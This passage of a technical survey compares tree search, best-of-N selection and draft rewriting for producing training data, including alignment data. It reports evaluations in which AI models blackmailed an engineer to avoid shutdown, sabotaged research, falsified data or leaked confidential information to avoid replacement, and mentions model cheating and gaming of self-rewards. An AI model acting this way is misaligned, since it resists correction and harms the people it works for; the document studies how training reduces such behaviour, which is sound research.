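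The step values may be the hardest problem to fix, because rollouts give the least information on the problems where search could help most. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each one right 70% of the time, so that a complete attempt succeeds 2.8% of the time. After a correct first step, a rollout still succeeds only 4% of the time. There is an 85% chance that all four rollouts from that step will fail, which makes it look no better than a wrong step. If the generator gets each step right 98% of the time, rollouts are much more informative, but independent attempts already succeed 82% of the time, which leaves search less room to help.

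### DeepSeek's failed attempt

*DeepSeek-R1* describes an early attempt at tree search that the team later abandoned. The team prompted the model to break its answers into smaller parts and used a pre-trained value model to guide the search. They then trained the generator and the value model on the resulting questions and answers, and intended to repeat the cycle as AlphaZero does.

One of the two reasons they give for the failure is that the number of possible continuations grows far faster in text than in chess. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, explains that the developers limited how many times the search could extend each node. This kept the search manageable but could trap it in a local optimum, where it keeps improving a mediocre approach instead of finding a better one.

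The other reason is that the value model guides every step, so its errors affect all the text the search generates. The developers found it difficult to train a value model that could score small steps accurately. In Go, the value model improved from round to round and made the next search stronger, but the developers couldn't reproduce this with text.

DeepSeek concludes that tree search is difficult to use for repeated self-improvement, but says it can still improve answers at deployment when a pre-trained value model guides it. DeepSeek gives no scores or token counts for its attempt, so other developers can't tell how close it came to working.

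### FastMCTS

Li and colleagues changed MCTS in three ways to make it more efficient at producing training data:

- The search keeps every rollout. Each step becomes a node in the tree, and each finished response can go into the dataset if it is correct.
- It doesn't always continue to the edge of the tree. If nearly all or very few of the responses through a node are correct, the search can stop there and write new continuations. On easy problems, this produces more varied solutions. On hard ones, it concentrates effort around a beginning that has led to at least one right answer.
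- It multiplies the exploration constant by the node's success rate. The search therefore tries more alternatives where most responses succeed and stays closer to the best known step where most fail.

The researchers compared FastMCTS with independent sampling on 46,000 difficult English-language problems, using Qwen2.5-72B as the generator. FastMCTS produced an average of 5.88 correct responses per problem from 26,200 tokens, while independent sampling produced 3.46 from 27,800. On 50,000 Chinese problems, FastMCTS produced 13.70 correct responses from 17,400 tokens, and independent sampling produced 8.15 from 18,200.

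Most of this advantage comes from a higher share of correct responses, not from saving tokens on shared beginnings. In the English experiment, independent sampling drew 30 responses per problem, while FastMCTS drew 33, starting with three and adding two in each of 15 further passes. About 18% of FastMCTS's responses were correct, compared with 12% of the independent ones, because the search favors beginnings that have already led to right answers. Its responses took about 790 new tokens each, compared with about 930 for independent ones, a saving of only 14%.

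A method can produce more correct responses without solving many more problems. With 25 responses to each of 300 AIME problems, FastMCTS averaged 7.95 correct responses per problem and solved 61.7% of the problems, while independent sampling averaged 7.22 and solved 61.3%. When both methods used the same number of tokens, FastMCTS did solve more problems. Li and colleagues attribute this to a further change, which put a different random set of worked examples in the prompt for each new branch, but independent sampling could use varied prompts too.

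The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the English data. The table shows its average score on eight mathematics benchmarks. It scored 49.7 before training.

| Most responses kept per problem | Independent: examples | Independent: score | FastMCTS: examples | FastMCTS: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111,000 | 52.4 | 132,000 | 54.8 |
| 10 | 167,000 | 52.0 | 223,000 | 54.7 |
| 16 | 197,000 | 52.7 | 288,000 | 55.6 |

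The paper's headline gain is 3.9 points, but the gain from fine-tuning alone is 2.4 to 2.9. The larger figure compares the student trained on independent responses, which scored 52.7, with the FastMCTS student, which scored 56.6 after an additional round of preference training on pairs from its trees. The first student had no such round, although a developer could have paired correct and wrong independent responses to provide one.

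The FastMCTS datasets were also 19% to 46% larger, so the comparison mixes the effects of quality and quantity. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the student trained on 132,000 FastMCTS examples beat the one trained on 197,000 independently sampled examples. The balance of difficulty may matter more. FastMCTS produced only 6% more correct responses than independent sampling for the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale, but about twice as many for the middle and next-hardest levels. Drawing more independent responses for hard prompts, as DART-Math does, could have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

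Much of the measured gain comes from small tests. With up to 16 responses per problem, about three quarters of the improvement came from AIME 2024, where the FastMCTS student answered three more of the 30 questions, and AMC 2023, where it answered three more of the 40. On the 2024 Chinese university entrance exam, the students trained on FastMCTS's Chinese data answered one more of the 69 questions in each comparison. The results consistently favor FastMCTS, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

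### TreeRL

Hou and colleagues used a simpler tree for online reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes six complete responses. In each response, the algorithm finds the two tokens that the model considered least probable when it wrote them (the paper calls this measure "entropy"), ignoring tokens near the end. The model then writes two new continuations from each of these points. Common branching points include "Since", "But" and "Wait", where the reasoning may take a new direction.

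Each tree contains an original response and four continuations, so the six trees contain 30 responses. A continuation from a random place is half as long as a complete response on average, so four continuations take about as many tokens as two complete responses. Each tree should therefore take about as many tokens as three independent responses, and all six trees about as many as 18. The measured total, 22,268 tokens, matches this estimate almost exactly.

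On 500 competition problems, larger trees produced at least one correct response for 71.0% of the problems, using about 78,000 tokens per problem. Sampling 64 independent responses used about 79,000 tokens per problem and reached 67.4%. Trees that branched at random places reached 70.0% but used 15% more tokens than the entropy-guided ones. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding branches to complete responses, and less from choosing where to branch.

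TreeRL also uses the tree to assign credit to individual steps. The value $V(s)$ of a step is the share of correct responses among those that pass through it. If $n$ responses do so, the step's reward is

$$R(s) = \frac{\left[V(s) - V(\text{root})\right] + \left[V(s) - V(\text{parent})\right]}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $V(\text{root})$ is the share of all the responses that are correct, and $V(\text{parent})$ is the value of the preceding step. Suppose 40% of all responses are correct, the preceding step has a value of 0.5, and three of the four responses through the current step are correct. The reward is then $(0.35 + 0.25)/2 = 0.30$. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ compensates for training on the shared step several times. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key would give every step in a response the same credit.

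The table shows average scores on six mathematics and programming benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning used 16 independent responses per prompt, which took slightly fewer tokens to generate than the 30 responses from the tree.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36.0 | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| GLM4-9B | 24.7 | 27.2 | 29.3 |

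The two methods had similar generation budgets, but TreeRL trained on almost twice as many responses. When Hou and colleagues trained the Qwen model on only 16 of the tree's responses, its average score fell by 3.2 points, to about the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. The step rewards and the choice of branching points weren't enough to produce a gain without the extra responses.

With the extra training included, TreeRL's 30 responses take about 1.7 times the total compute of 16 independent ones, at $2P$ FLOPs per token for generation and $6P$ for training. Ordinary reinforcement learning could use about 27 independent responses per prompt for the same total, but the experiments don't include that comparison. Generating the trees also took about twice as long, although they needed only one more round after the initial responses.

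TreeRL made little difference outside mathematics and code. It averaged 64.9 on three general benchmarks, compared with 64.2 for ordinary reinforcement learning. It scored higher on IFEval, slightly lower on Arena-Hard, which measures human-like preferences, and the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

### How accurate the selector needs to be

Best-of-N uses a selector's scores once, to choose among finished responses, while tree search uses them for many choices within a response. If a search has to choose correctly ten times in a row and can't return to an earlier step, a selector that is right 90% of the time gets all ten choices right 35% of the time. At 80% accuracy, this falls to 11%. Real searches can go back, but only if later scores reveal the mistake.

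Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how accurate a selector must be for tree search to be useful. CodeLlama-13B solved grade-school mathematics problems with short programs and wrote database queries. The researchers simulated selectors of different quality by randomly reversing a score based on the correct answer. Choosing among complete programs worked better than tree search when the selector was 80% accurate or less, but tree search improved sharply at 90% and began to outperform it.

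The models then available mostly fell short of this level. Given one correct and one wrong query, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time, though the figure was 94% for the mathematics programs. Running the queries and showing the selector the results helped considerably, raising CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on one of the database tests from 49% to 80%. Current models are much stronger, so the 90% requirement is a better guide than the 2024 scores to whether search will work.

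With a fine-tuned selector that could see the query results, choosing among complete queries gave 70.3% accuracy on Spider, a standard database test, compared with 67.5% for tree search. With a perfect selector, tree search did better, at 76.2% compared with 71.0%. On Bird, a harder database test, tree search with the fine-tuned selector took 266 seconds per question, compared with 16 for choosing among complete queries. Tree search with that selector therefore did worse despite taking much more time, and an equal budget would probably have widened the difference.

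Chen and colleagues traced many failures to the selector giving a wrong partial program a high score. The search then kept extending that program and hardly explored anything else. Even a perfect selector didn't always help early on, because all available steps could score zero until a rollout found a correct program.

### When a larger search makes results worse

More search can also reduce accuracy. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) tested an AlphaZero-style search with a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and a value model trained for each task. The paper's alternative, ReSCALE, changes how the search divides its passes. The table shows average percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on the Game of 24.

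| Test and budget | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, up to 2,000 tokens | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| GSM8K, 6,000 to 8,000 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| GSM8K, 16,000 to 18,000 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Game of 24, up to 2,000 tokens | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Game of 24, 2,000 to 4,000 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Game of 24, 4,000 to 6,000 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

In the failed cases the researchers examined, the AlphaZero-style search revisited a few steps too often. It then tended to choose the most visited step, even when it had barely tried a better one. Larger budgets made this imbalance worse.

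ReSCALE divides the passes by "sequential halving", which tries every possible first step but spends most of the passes on the strongest ones. With eight steps and 24 passes, it gives each step one pass and drops the worst four. It then gives two passes to each of the remaining four, drops two more, and gives four passes to each of the last two. ReSCALE also adds random noise to the initial ranking. In a separate GSM8K test, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

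In his blog post *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO* (2026), in a passage quoted by Feedbagel, Ayush Tambde cites Finbarr Timbers's suggestion that DeepSeek's tree search failed because it selected steps with UCT instead of pUCT, which also accounts for the probability the generator assigns to each step. That choice may have contributed, but Ugadiarov and colleagues' AlphaZero-style search used pUCT and still got worse at large budgets.

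Tree search beat best-of-32 with the same value model on both tasks. The difference was small on GSM8K, where best-of-32 scored 53.4% with 3,500 tokens. On the Game of 24, best-of-32 scored 54.1% with 2,500 tokens, well below the small searches. The researchers didn't increase N to match the token budgets of the larger searches. These scores also understate the value of independent sampling for training data when an answer key is available, because the developer can keep every correct candidate instead of relying on the value model to pick one.

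### When search should pay

Search can help most when solutions are long, complete attempts rarely succeed and partial work can be checked. In the earlier ten-step example, the generator gets each step right 70% of the time. Independent sampling needs about 35 complete attempts for one success on average, or roughly 350 steps. If a perfect checker could reject each wrong step immediately, the generator would need only about 14 steps. At 98% accuracy per step, independent sampling needs about 12 steps and search with a perfect checker about 10, so even a perfect checker would save little.

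Formal theorem proving comes close to this ideal. In a language such as Lean, the generator writes a proof in steps, and after each step the proof checker either reports an error or returns the statements that remain to be proved. The search can discard invalid steps without running a rollout, and no reward model is needed to confirm that a finished proof is correct.

The checker can also divide a problem into independent parts. To prove that $n(n+1)$ is always even, the generator might consider even and odd values of $n$ separately. If it can prove each case 10% of the time, it will prove both in a single attempt only 1% of the time, so independent sampling needs 100 attempts on average. Tree search can keep the proof of one case while it works on the other, so it needs about ten attempts at each. When two routes leave the same statement to prove, the search can also prove it just once.

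The checker confirms that a step is valid, but a valid step can leave a statement that is harder to prove than the original. The search therefore still needs a way to judge which branches are promising. If the generator can already write most of the proofs in one attempt, independent sampling is simpler and may take less compute.

Tambde's experiment also suggests that the task matters. Tambde used MCTS to find better responses and trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on them with PPO. According to a Korean summary of the post, *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*, Tambde first tested this on GSM8K, where the result differed little from GRPO's. Tambde then switched to Countdown, a game of combining four numbers to reach a target. Without search at test time, the trained model averaged 11.3% over 16 attempts. The model scored 3.1% before training, 7.7% with best-of-N and 8.4% after training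 with CISPO, another reinforcement learning method.

This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn from search, but it doesn't show that search is better at an equal budget. Tambde acknowledges that MCTS used more compute than GRPO to produce each training sample. Tambde also chose Countdown because it suits search, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where partial answers are harder to judge.

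Tree search is much less suited to most alignment data. A letter to a landlord that begins "I am writing about the broken heating" could become firm, vague or threatening, and no checker can predict which from the opening. Wei and colleagues conclude that on open-ended tasks, search is usually only marginally better than strong ordinary methods. They also advise against it when the problems are short or easy, when the selector's scores are only weakly related to quality, or when scoring takes most of the compute.

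Independent sampling is therefore the better starting point for alignment data. Search is worth adopting only if it produces a better student for the same total compute, including scoring.

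## Rewriting drafts for alignment data that has no answer key

A developer of alignment data can independently sample many candidate responses, but choosing among them is harder. The developer could instead use the same compute for rewriting. A model drafts a response, then the same model or another one revises it using written guidance.

### What selection can't supply

People often disagree about which of two responses is better. For *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hired 162 people to compare responses against written principles. A rater agreed with the majority of the other raters in 52% to 73% of cases, depending on the test.

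Without an answer key, the selector is usually a judge or a reward model, often with much the same training as the generator. If the generator treats a hint about the landlord's unpaid taxes as fair pressure, a judge built on the same model probably will too. Drawing more candidates doesn't help with a mistake that both make. STAIR's search has the same weakness because it relies on the model's ratings of its own answers.

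Selection also helps little when almost every candidate behaves well. Suppose all sixteen letters to the landlord leave out threats, some because the generator considered whether a threat would be fair and others because it never considered one. A judge that checks for threats passes them all, although they may teach the student different things.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that what a model learns from fine-tuning conversations can depend on its earlier training. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport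 and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

Best-of-N sampling can make a given kind of response at most N times more common, so if the generator very rarely writes good explanations, they will stay scarce in the selected data. A reviser could add an explanation to every draft, though it could also add new faults.

### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

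In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used rewriting to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harmful responses. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often went along with harmful requests. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The researchers then prompt the model to identify anything harmful in its reply, and it writes a critique pointing out the invasion of privacy. They next prompt it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against the plan. The training example contains only the user's request and the new reply.

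The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each revision. For each of 182,831 prompts, a model wrote a draft, then critiqued and revised it four times. This took nine generations per prompt and produced about 731,000 revisions in total. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, together with ordinary helpful responses to other prompts.

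The first revision removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness score from a reward model trained on human comparisons, but the helpfulness score fell. Bai and colleagues warn that these scores become less reliable as they get higher, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

The researchers also tried asking for a revision without a critique first. Small models did better with the critique, but it made no noticeable difference for large ones. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. The instruction to remove harmful content may account for most of that improvement. The researchers kept the critiques because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

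Crowdworkers found the resulting student less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues used revision mainly to move the model's responses in the right direction, so that later reinforcement learning would need less exploration. In that stage, a model picked the less harmful of two responses, and a reward model was trained on those choices. This stage made the model much less harmful still, but it also led to overoptimization, as overtrained models became harsh or told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

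### Writing with the rules in view

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a shorter procedure. It starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each safety-related prompt, the developers put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy into the system prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. A reward model, also given the policy, filters the results. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts, fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, and train it further by reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

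This procedure gives the model the extra information before it writes and selects responses afterwards, without rewriting any of them. Because the student has to reproduce reasoning about a policy that is no longer in its prompt, it learns what the policy requires. OpenAI points out that in Constitutional AI, by contrast, the principles influence the responses but don't appear in the training text.

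Deleting an instruction before training caused problems in Azarbal and colleagues' coding experiment because the instruction had encouraged the model to cheat. Here the deleted instruction encourages good conduct, so a student model benefits from absorbing some of its influence.

OpenAI used the method on its o-series models and reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in much more than their safety data, so the comparison can't show how much the policy text or the filter contributed.

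Other researchers have since used the method to pass safety reasoning from stronger models to weaker ones. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that larger teachers gave harmful responses to fewer of the training prompts, so the choice of teacher affects how many harmful responses need to be filtered out.

Li and colleagues used the fine-tuning stage as a baseline in their midtraining experiments. In their tests, the model managed a company's email, learned that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Fine-tuning on conversations with reasoning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 48% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 14% for Qwen3-32B. When the models were trained before fine-tuning on documents explaining the intended principles and the reasons for them, the rates fell to 5% and 7%.

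As the number of conversations grew to as many as 80,000, the baseline caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought the rate close to zero. At least on this test, more demonstrations can apparently make up for missing explanations.

### Filtering and rewriting in *Teaching Claude Why*

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on filtering and rewriting alignment data. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes acted in seriously harmful ways, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tested for this behavior with three kinds of scenario, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three.

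They think the cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories. One sign of this was that it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

The obvious remedy was to train on similar traps. Claude generated tens of thousands, and a judge kept only transcripts in which the assistant avoided the trap. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these, or 30 million tokens, reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by Anthropic's reward model score worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging what behavior was appropriate in these situations.

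The weak result makes sense because such a filter changes the data so little. If Sonnet 4 resisted the training traps about as often as the test traps, 78% of its transcripts would have passed. The formula for rejection sampling then gives the filtered data a KL divergence of only 0.25 from the model's usual output. The filter removed the bad behavior but left transcripts the model would have written anyway.

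The researchers then changed how the model wrote the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt. They generated the transcripts, filtered them in the same way and deleted the instructions before training. In the best version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, reject deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

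Two of the transcripts show what the instructions changed. In one written without the instructions, an assistant that inspects ships has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It mostly discusses its goals and the rival's poor safety record, then declines in a couple of sentences. In another, written with the instructions, an assistant could falsify performance data to protect its position. It works through its obligations, acknowledges that the performance measure is unfair, and decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The judge would keep both transcripts because neither assistant commits the sabotage or fraud available to it.

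Kutasov and colleagues also tried the opposite instruction, which told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Training on well-behaved responses with this instruction in the prompt reduced misbehavior more. This fits Azarbal and colleagues' finding that a student model learns from the contrast between a response and its prompt, as well as from the response itself.

### A small dataset of difficult advice

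Training on traps that closely resemble the test can lower the measured rate of misbehavior without making the model behave better elsewhere, which makes the test less useful as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such traps, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

The researchers therefore built a dataset in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude gives advice. The pipeline has six steps:

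1. Claude divides its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should think and behave, into sections that different prompts can address.
2. It invents situations in which someone needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. It drafts the prompt.
4. It reviews the prompt and rewrites it. Early drafts often had users who introduced themselves by name or gave more background than a real person would.
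5. It writes a first response under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. It reads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to match that section as closely as possible.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval, because recent attacks have exploited the approval delay. Claude declines to name a new limit. It asks what caused an earlier automated outage, suggests letting software take small, reversible actions immediately, and recommends keeping human approval for anything that could disrupt service.

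The dataset contained only 3 million tokens, but it worked as well as 85 million tokens of traps. The table compares the datasets.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Traps, filtered by a judge | 30 million | 15% |
| Traps, with added instructions and a filter | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
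| Difficult advice, all six steps | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the prompts | Not reported | 2% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the responses | Not reported | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did better on a broader alignment assessment than the models trained on traps, which suggests that it learned more than how to pass this test.

Almost all the benefit came from rewriting the responses. Without that step the rate was 19%, barely below the starting point, even though Claude had been told to follow the constitution when writing the responses. Skipping the prompt rewrite raised the rate to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

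Added instructions were enough for the traps but not for the advice, possibly because a trap transcript shows the right action in a situation much like the test, so it helps even if its reasoning is only fair. Advice about a power grid contains no such action, so it can affect test results only through the reasoning and values it expresses, which would make their quality more important. Kutasov and colleagues don't test this explanation.

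Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the drafts, rewrote them and served as the student. The researchers didn't use the larger Claude Opus 4 to generate data because it was more prone to the behavior they wanted to remove. The improvement therefore came from giving the same model the right section of the constitution and a second chance to apply it, not from a stronger teacher.

The experiments don't compare rewriting with best-of-N at equal compute. If the review in step six is about as long as a response, each finished example takes roughly as much generated text as three responses. A fair comparison would sample three responses under the same added instruction and have a judge pick the best using the same section of the constitution. The filter in the first experiment was much cruder, because it checked only whether the assistant avoided the trap. A judge that graded the reasoning might have chosen better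 transcripts, although the reward model's poor performance is a reason to doubt this.

The findings also come from one company and mainly from two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could combine steps three and four, and possibly five and six. If a newer model can write the final version in one attempt, a separate rewrite would improve it less.

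The same project also used rewriting to produce documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Claude wrote the drafts, a fresh instance of Claude revised each one, and a scoring step removed the weak ones. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't report how much rewriting and selection each contributed.

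### Reflect: revising only when a principle is at risk

All of this assumes that a model can recognize a poor response more easily than it can avoid writing one. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make that claim explicitly in *Reflect* and build a procedure on it. The model drafts a response with the full list of principles in its prompt, then rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, it writes a critique and a revision; otherwise it keeps the draft.

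The researchers tested Reflect with unusual principles, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context, because the models had no earlier training on them. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, judged the results. On a list of twelve principles, the share of ratings counted as violations fell from 7.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 47.3% to 13.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With GPT-4.1 mini, Reflect used five times as many tokens as a single draft. The main experiments compare Reflect only with the unrevised draft, although best-of-five would have been a natural comparison.

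Revising every draft can waste tokens or even make responses worse. On a simpler list of principles that GPT-4.1 mini already followed, 0.27% of the ratings for unrevised drafts were violations. The rate was 0.20% with Reflect, which leaves most such drafts alone, and 0.60% after one cycle of a more thorough revision method, which used 28 times as many tokens as a single draft. These rates represent only a few responses, but they are no reason to rewrite drafts that are already good.

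Bell and colleagues also used the revisions as training data. After fine-tuning on 1,664 of them, GPT-4.1 mini's average rating without any principles in the prompt rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. Training on pairs of drafts and revisions with DPO raised the rating only to 1.70, but the DPO run used a learning-rate setting 20 times lower, so the gap doesn't show that pairs are worse.

The high score may overstate what the student learned. Running Reflect with a fine-tuned model could give worse results than running it with the ordinary one. The researchers suspect the fine-tuned models had learned to mention the principles by name, which let weak responses pass the models' own ratings. They also think the judge favors responses that list the principles. A developer who trains on revisions should therefore test the student with a judge that wasn't used to produce them, and preferably with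 some human raters.

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues went on to train models to revise their own drafts. The models first learned from critiques and revisions that GPT-4.1 had written for their drafts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a revision if a judge preferred it to the model's draft, and a draft if the judge preferred it to the untrained model's response. Without the second reward, a model could have earned the first by writing bad drafts that were easy to improve.

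On principles the students had never seen, the judge preferred their responses to those of a prompted version of Reflect in 67% to 87% of comparisons across five models. Tülu 3 8B won 87% with a strong judge during training, 80% with the untrained Tülu model as the judge, and 64% after the first stage alone. Even a weak judge gave useful feedback when it only had to compare two versions of the same response. The trained models' final responses were twice as long on average, but the win rates changed little when the researchers counted only cases where the trained model's response was shorter.

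A model trained with a replication of Constitutional AI lost about 77% of comparisons on the new principles. The test put this model at a disadvantage because Constitutional AI fixes its principles during training.

### Rewriting where answers can be checked

Researchers can compare rewriting with selection more strictly in mathematics. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and trains to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token.

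This training works poorly when the student makes an early mistake. Suppose the student's answer to the shirt question begins "20% of 40 is 8, so the original price was". The teacher can continue the mistake with "48" or begin a correction with "Wait". If it favors "Wait", the student gets one useful hint. But the next hint applies to the student's own text, which continued with "48", so the teacher may suggest "Wait" again, and the student never gets the rest of the correction.

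Jiang and colleagues have the teacher rewrite the student's whole attempt, then train the student to match the teacher's probabilities along the rewritten solution. The teacher is either a separate, larger model or the student's starting model with a reference solution in its prompt.

With the second version, they trained Qwen3-4B on about 40,000 problems and measured its average accuracy on five competition tests. Rewriting gave 37.7% and took 5.5 hours. Drawing eight attempts per problem and training on those with correct answers gave 36.7% and took 42.9 hours, or 7.8 times as long. The difference is only one percentage point, and some of the tests have about 30 questions, but selection still scored lower despite the extra time.

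One reason is that selection yields no example when all eight attempts at a problem fail, while a reviser can turn a failed attempt into a usable example. For a larger student, Qwen3-8B, rewriting raised the share of correct training solutions from 65.8% to 81.4%.

The researchers also compared several kinds of training text at a fixed sampling budget, so drawing eight attempts per problem meant covering fewer problems. The table shows average accuracy on the same five tests.

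| Text used for distillation | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.3% | 41.4% |
| The student's attempt, unselected | 36.3% | 47.2% |
| The student's correct attempts out of eight | 36.0% | 49.4% |
| A solution by the larger Qwen3-14B | 36.1% | 49.3% |
| The reference solution | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| The student's attempt, rewritten | 37.7% | 50.1% |

By contrast, Guo and colleagues found in their audit that repairing wrong responses didn't improve on plain rejection sampling. Three differences between the experiments may explain the different results.

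In Guo and colleagues' study, the wrong responses came from a strong teacher that could already supply many correct ones to the same questions, so repairing the wrong ones could add little. Jiang and colleagues repaired the student's own failures, and using a more capable reviser also helped. When Qwen3-8B revised the attempts of the student, Qwen3-4B, without seeing any reference solution, Qwen3-4B reached 37.9%, compared with 35.8% for distillation on its unrevised attempts.

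When the 4B model revised its own attempts, the reference solution gave it information it lacked. Selection checked each attempt against only the final answer, although the teacher still had the full solution when it supplied token probabilities. The experiment therefore supports rewriting with a worked solution over selecting with an answer key, but it doesn't show that rewriting is better in general. Claude had a similar advantage in the advice pipeline, where it could see the relevant section of the constitution as it rewrote each response.

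Jiang and colleagues argue that a rewritten attempt suits the student because it builds on reasoning the student already uses. Their results only partly support this. For Qwen3-8B, training on reference solutions worked just as well on average, and the rewritten solutions were about nine times shorter than the student's attempts, so they can't have kept much of the original wording. Rewriting had a clearer advantage in coverage. With 16 attempts per question, the 8B student solved 76.5% of the questions after training on rewritten attempts and 74.0% after training on reference solutions. For the 4B student, the figures were 64.2% and 59.1%.

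Alignment data can offer all three advantages. The student can write the first drafts, a capable model can revise them, and a written constitution can supply the extra information. But a constitution is much less specific than a worked solution. Even when Qwen3-8B was shown the solution, almost a fifth of its rewritten answers were wrong, and the researchers knew this only because they had an answer key. A developer rewriting letters to landlords has no answer key and would have to find such failures by reading samples and testing the student.

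## What the extra generation costs and when it pays

Training on selected responses takes compute to generate the candidates, score them and train the student. For a model with $P$ parameters, estimates of about $2P$ FLOPs per generated token and $6P$ per training token are enough for a first comparison.

### Generation compared with training

For each prompt, a generator with $P_{\text{gen}}$ parameters writes $N$ candidates of $T$ tokens. The student, with $P_{\text{student}}$ parameters, then trains on one of them for $E$ epochs, or passes over the data. The ratio of generation compute to training compute is

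$$\frac{2 N P_{\text{gen}} T}{6 E P_{\text{student}} T} = \frac{N P_{\text{gen}}}{3 E P_{\text{student}}}$$

With a 70-billion-parameter generator, 16 candidates, an 8-billion-parameter student and two epochs, generation takes about 23 times as much compute as training. Generation is therefore 96% of the total, and halving the training compute would reduce the total by only 2%. Response length doesn't affect this ratio, because longer responses increase generation and training compute by the same factor.

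The table gives the ratio for other combinations, all with two epochs.

| Generator | Student | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 70B | 0.08 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 8B | 8B | 0.7 | 2.7 | 11 |
| 70B | 8B | 5.8 | 23 | 93 |

When the generator is much smaller than the student, generating even 64 candidates takes only slightly more compute than training the student. Bansal and colleagues recommend small generators for problems with answer keys, and this makes them especially attractive for large students.

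Scoring takes extra compute for every candidate, including the ones the developer discards. A reward model with $P$ parameters reads each candidate once, using about $2P$ FLOPs per token. An 8-billion-parameter reward model adds 11% to the compute of a 70-billion-parameter generator and raises the ratio from 23 to 26. A 70-billion-parameter judge doubles the ratio to 47, not counting the compute it uses to write its verdicts.

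When rejection sampling keeps every success, the average number of draws per kept response replaces $N$. At a 1% success rate, that average is 100.

### Training once or sampling for every user

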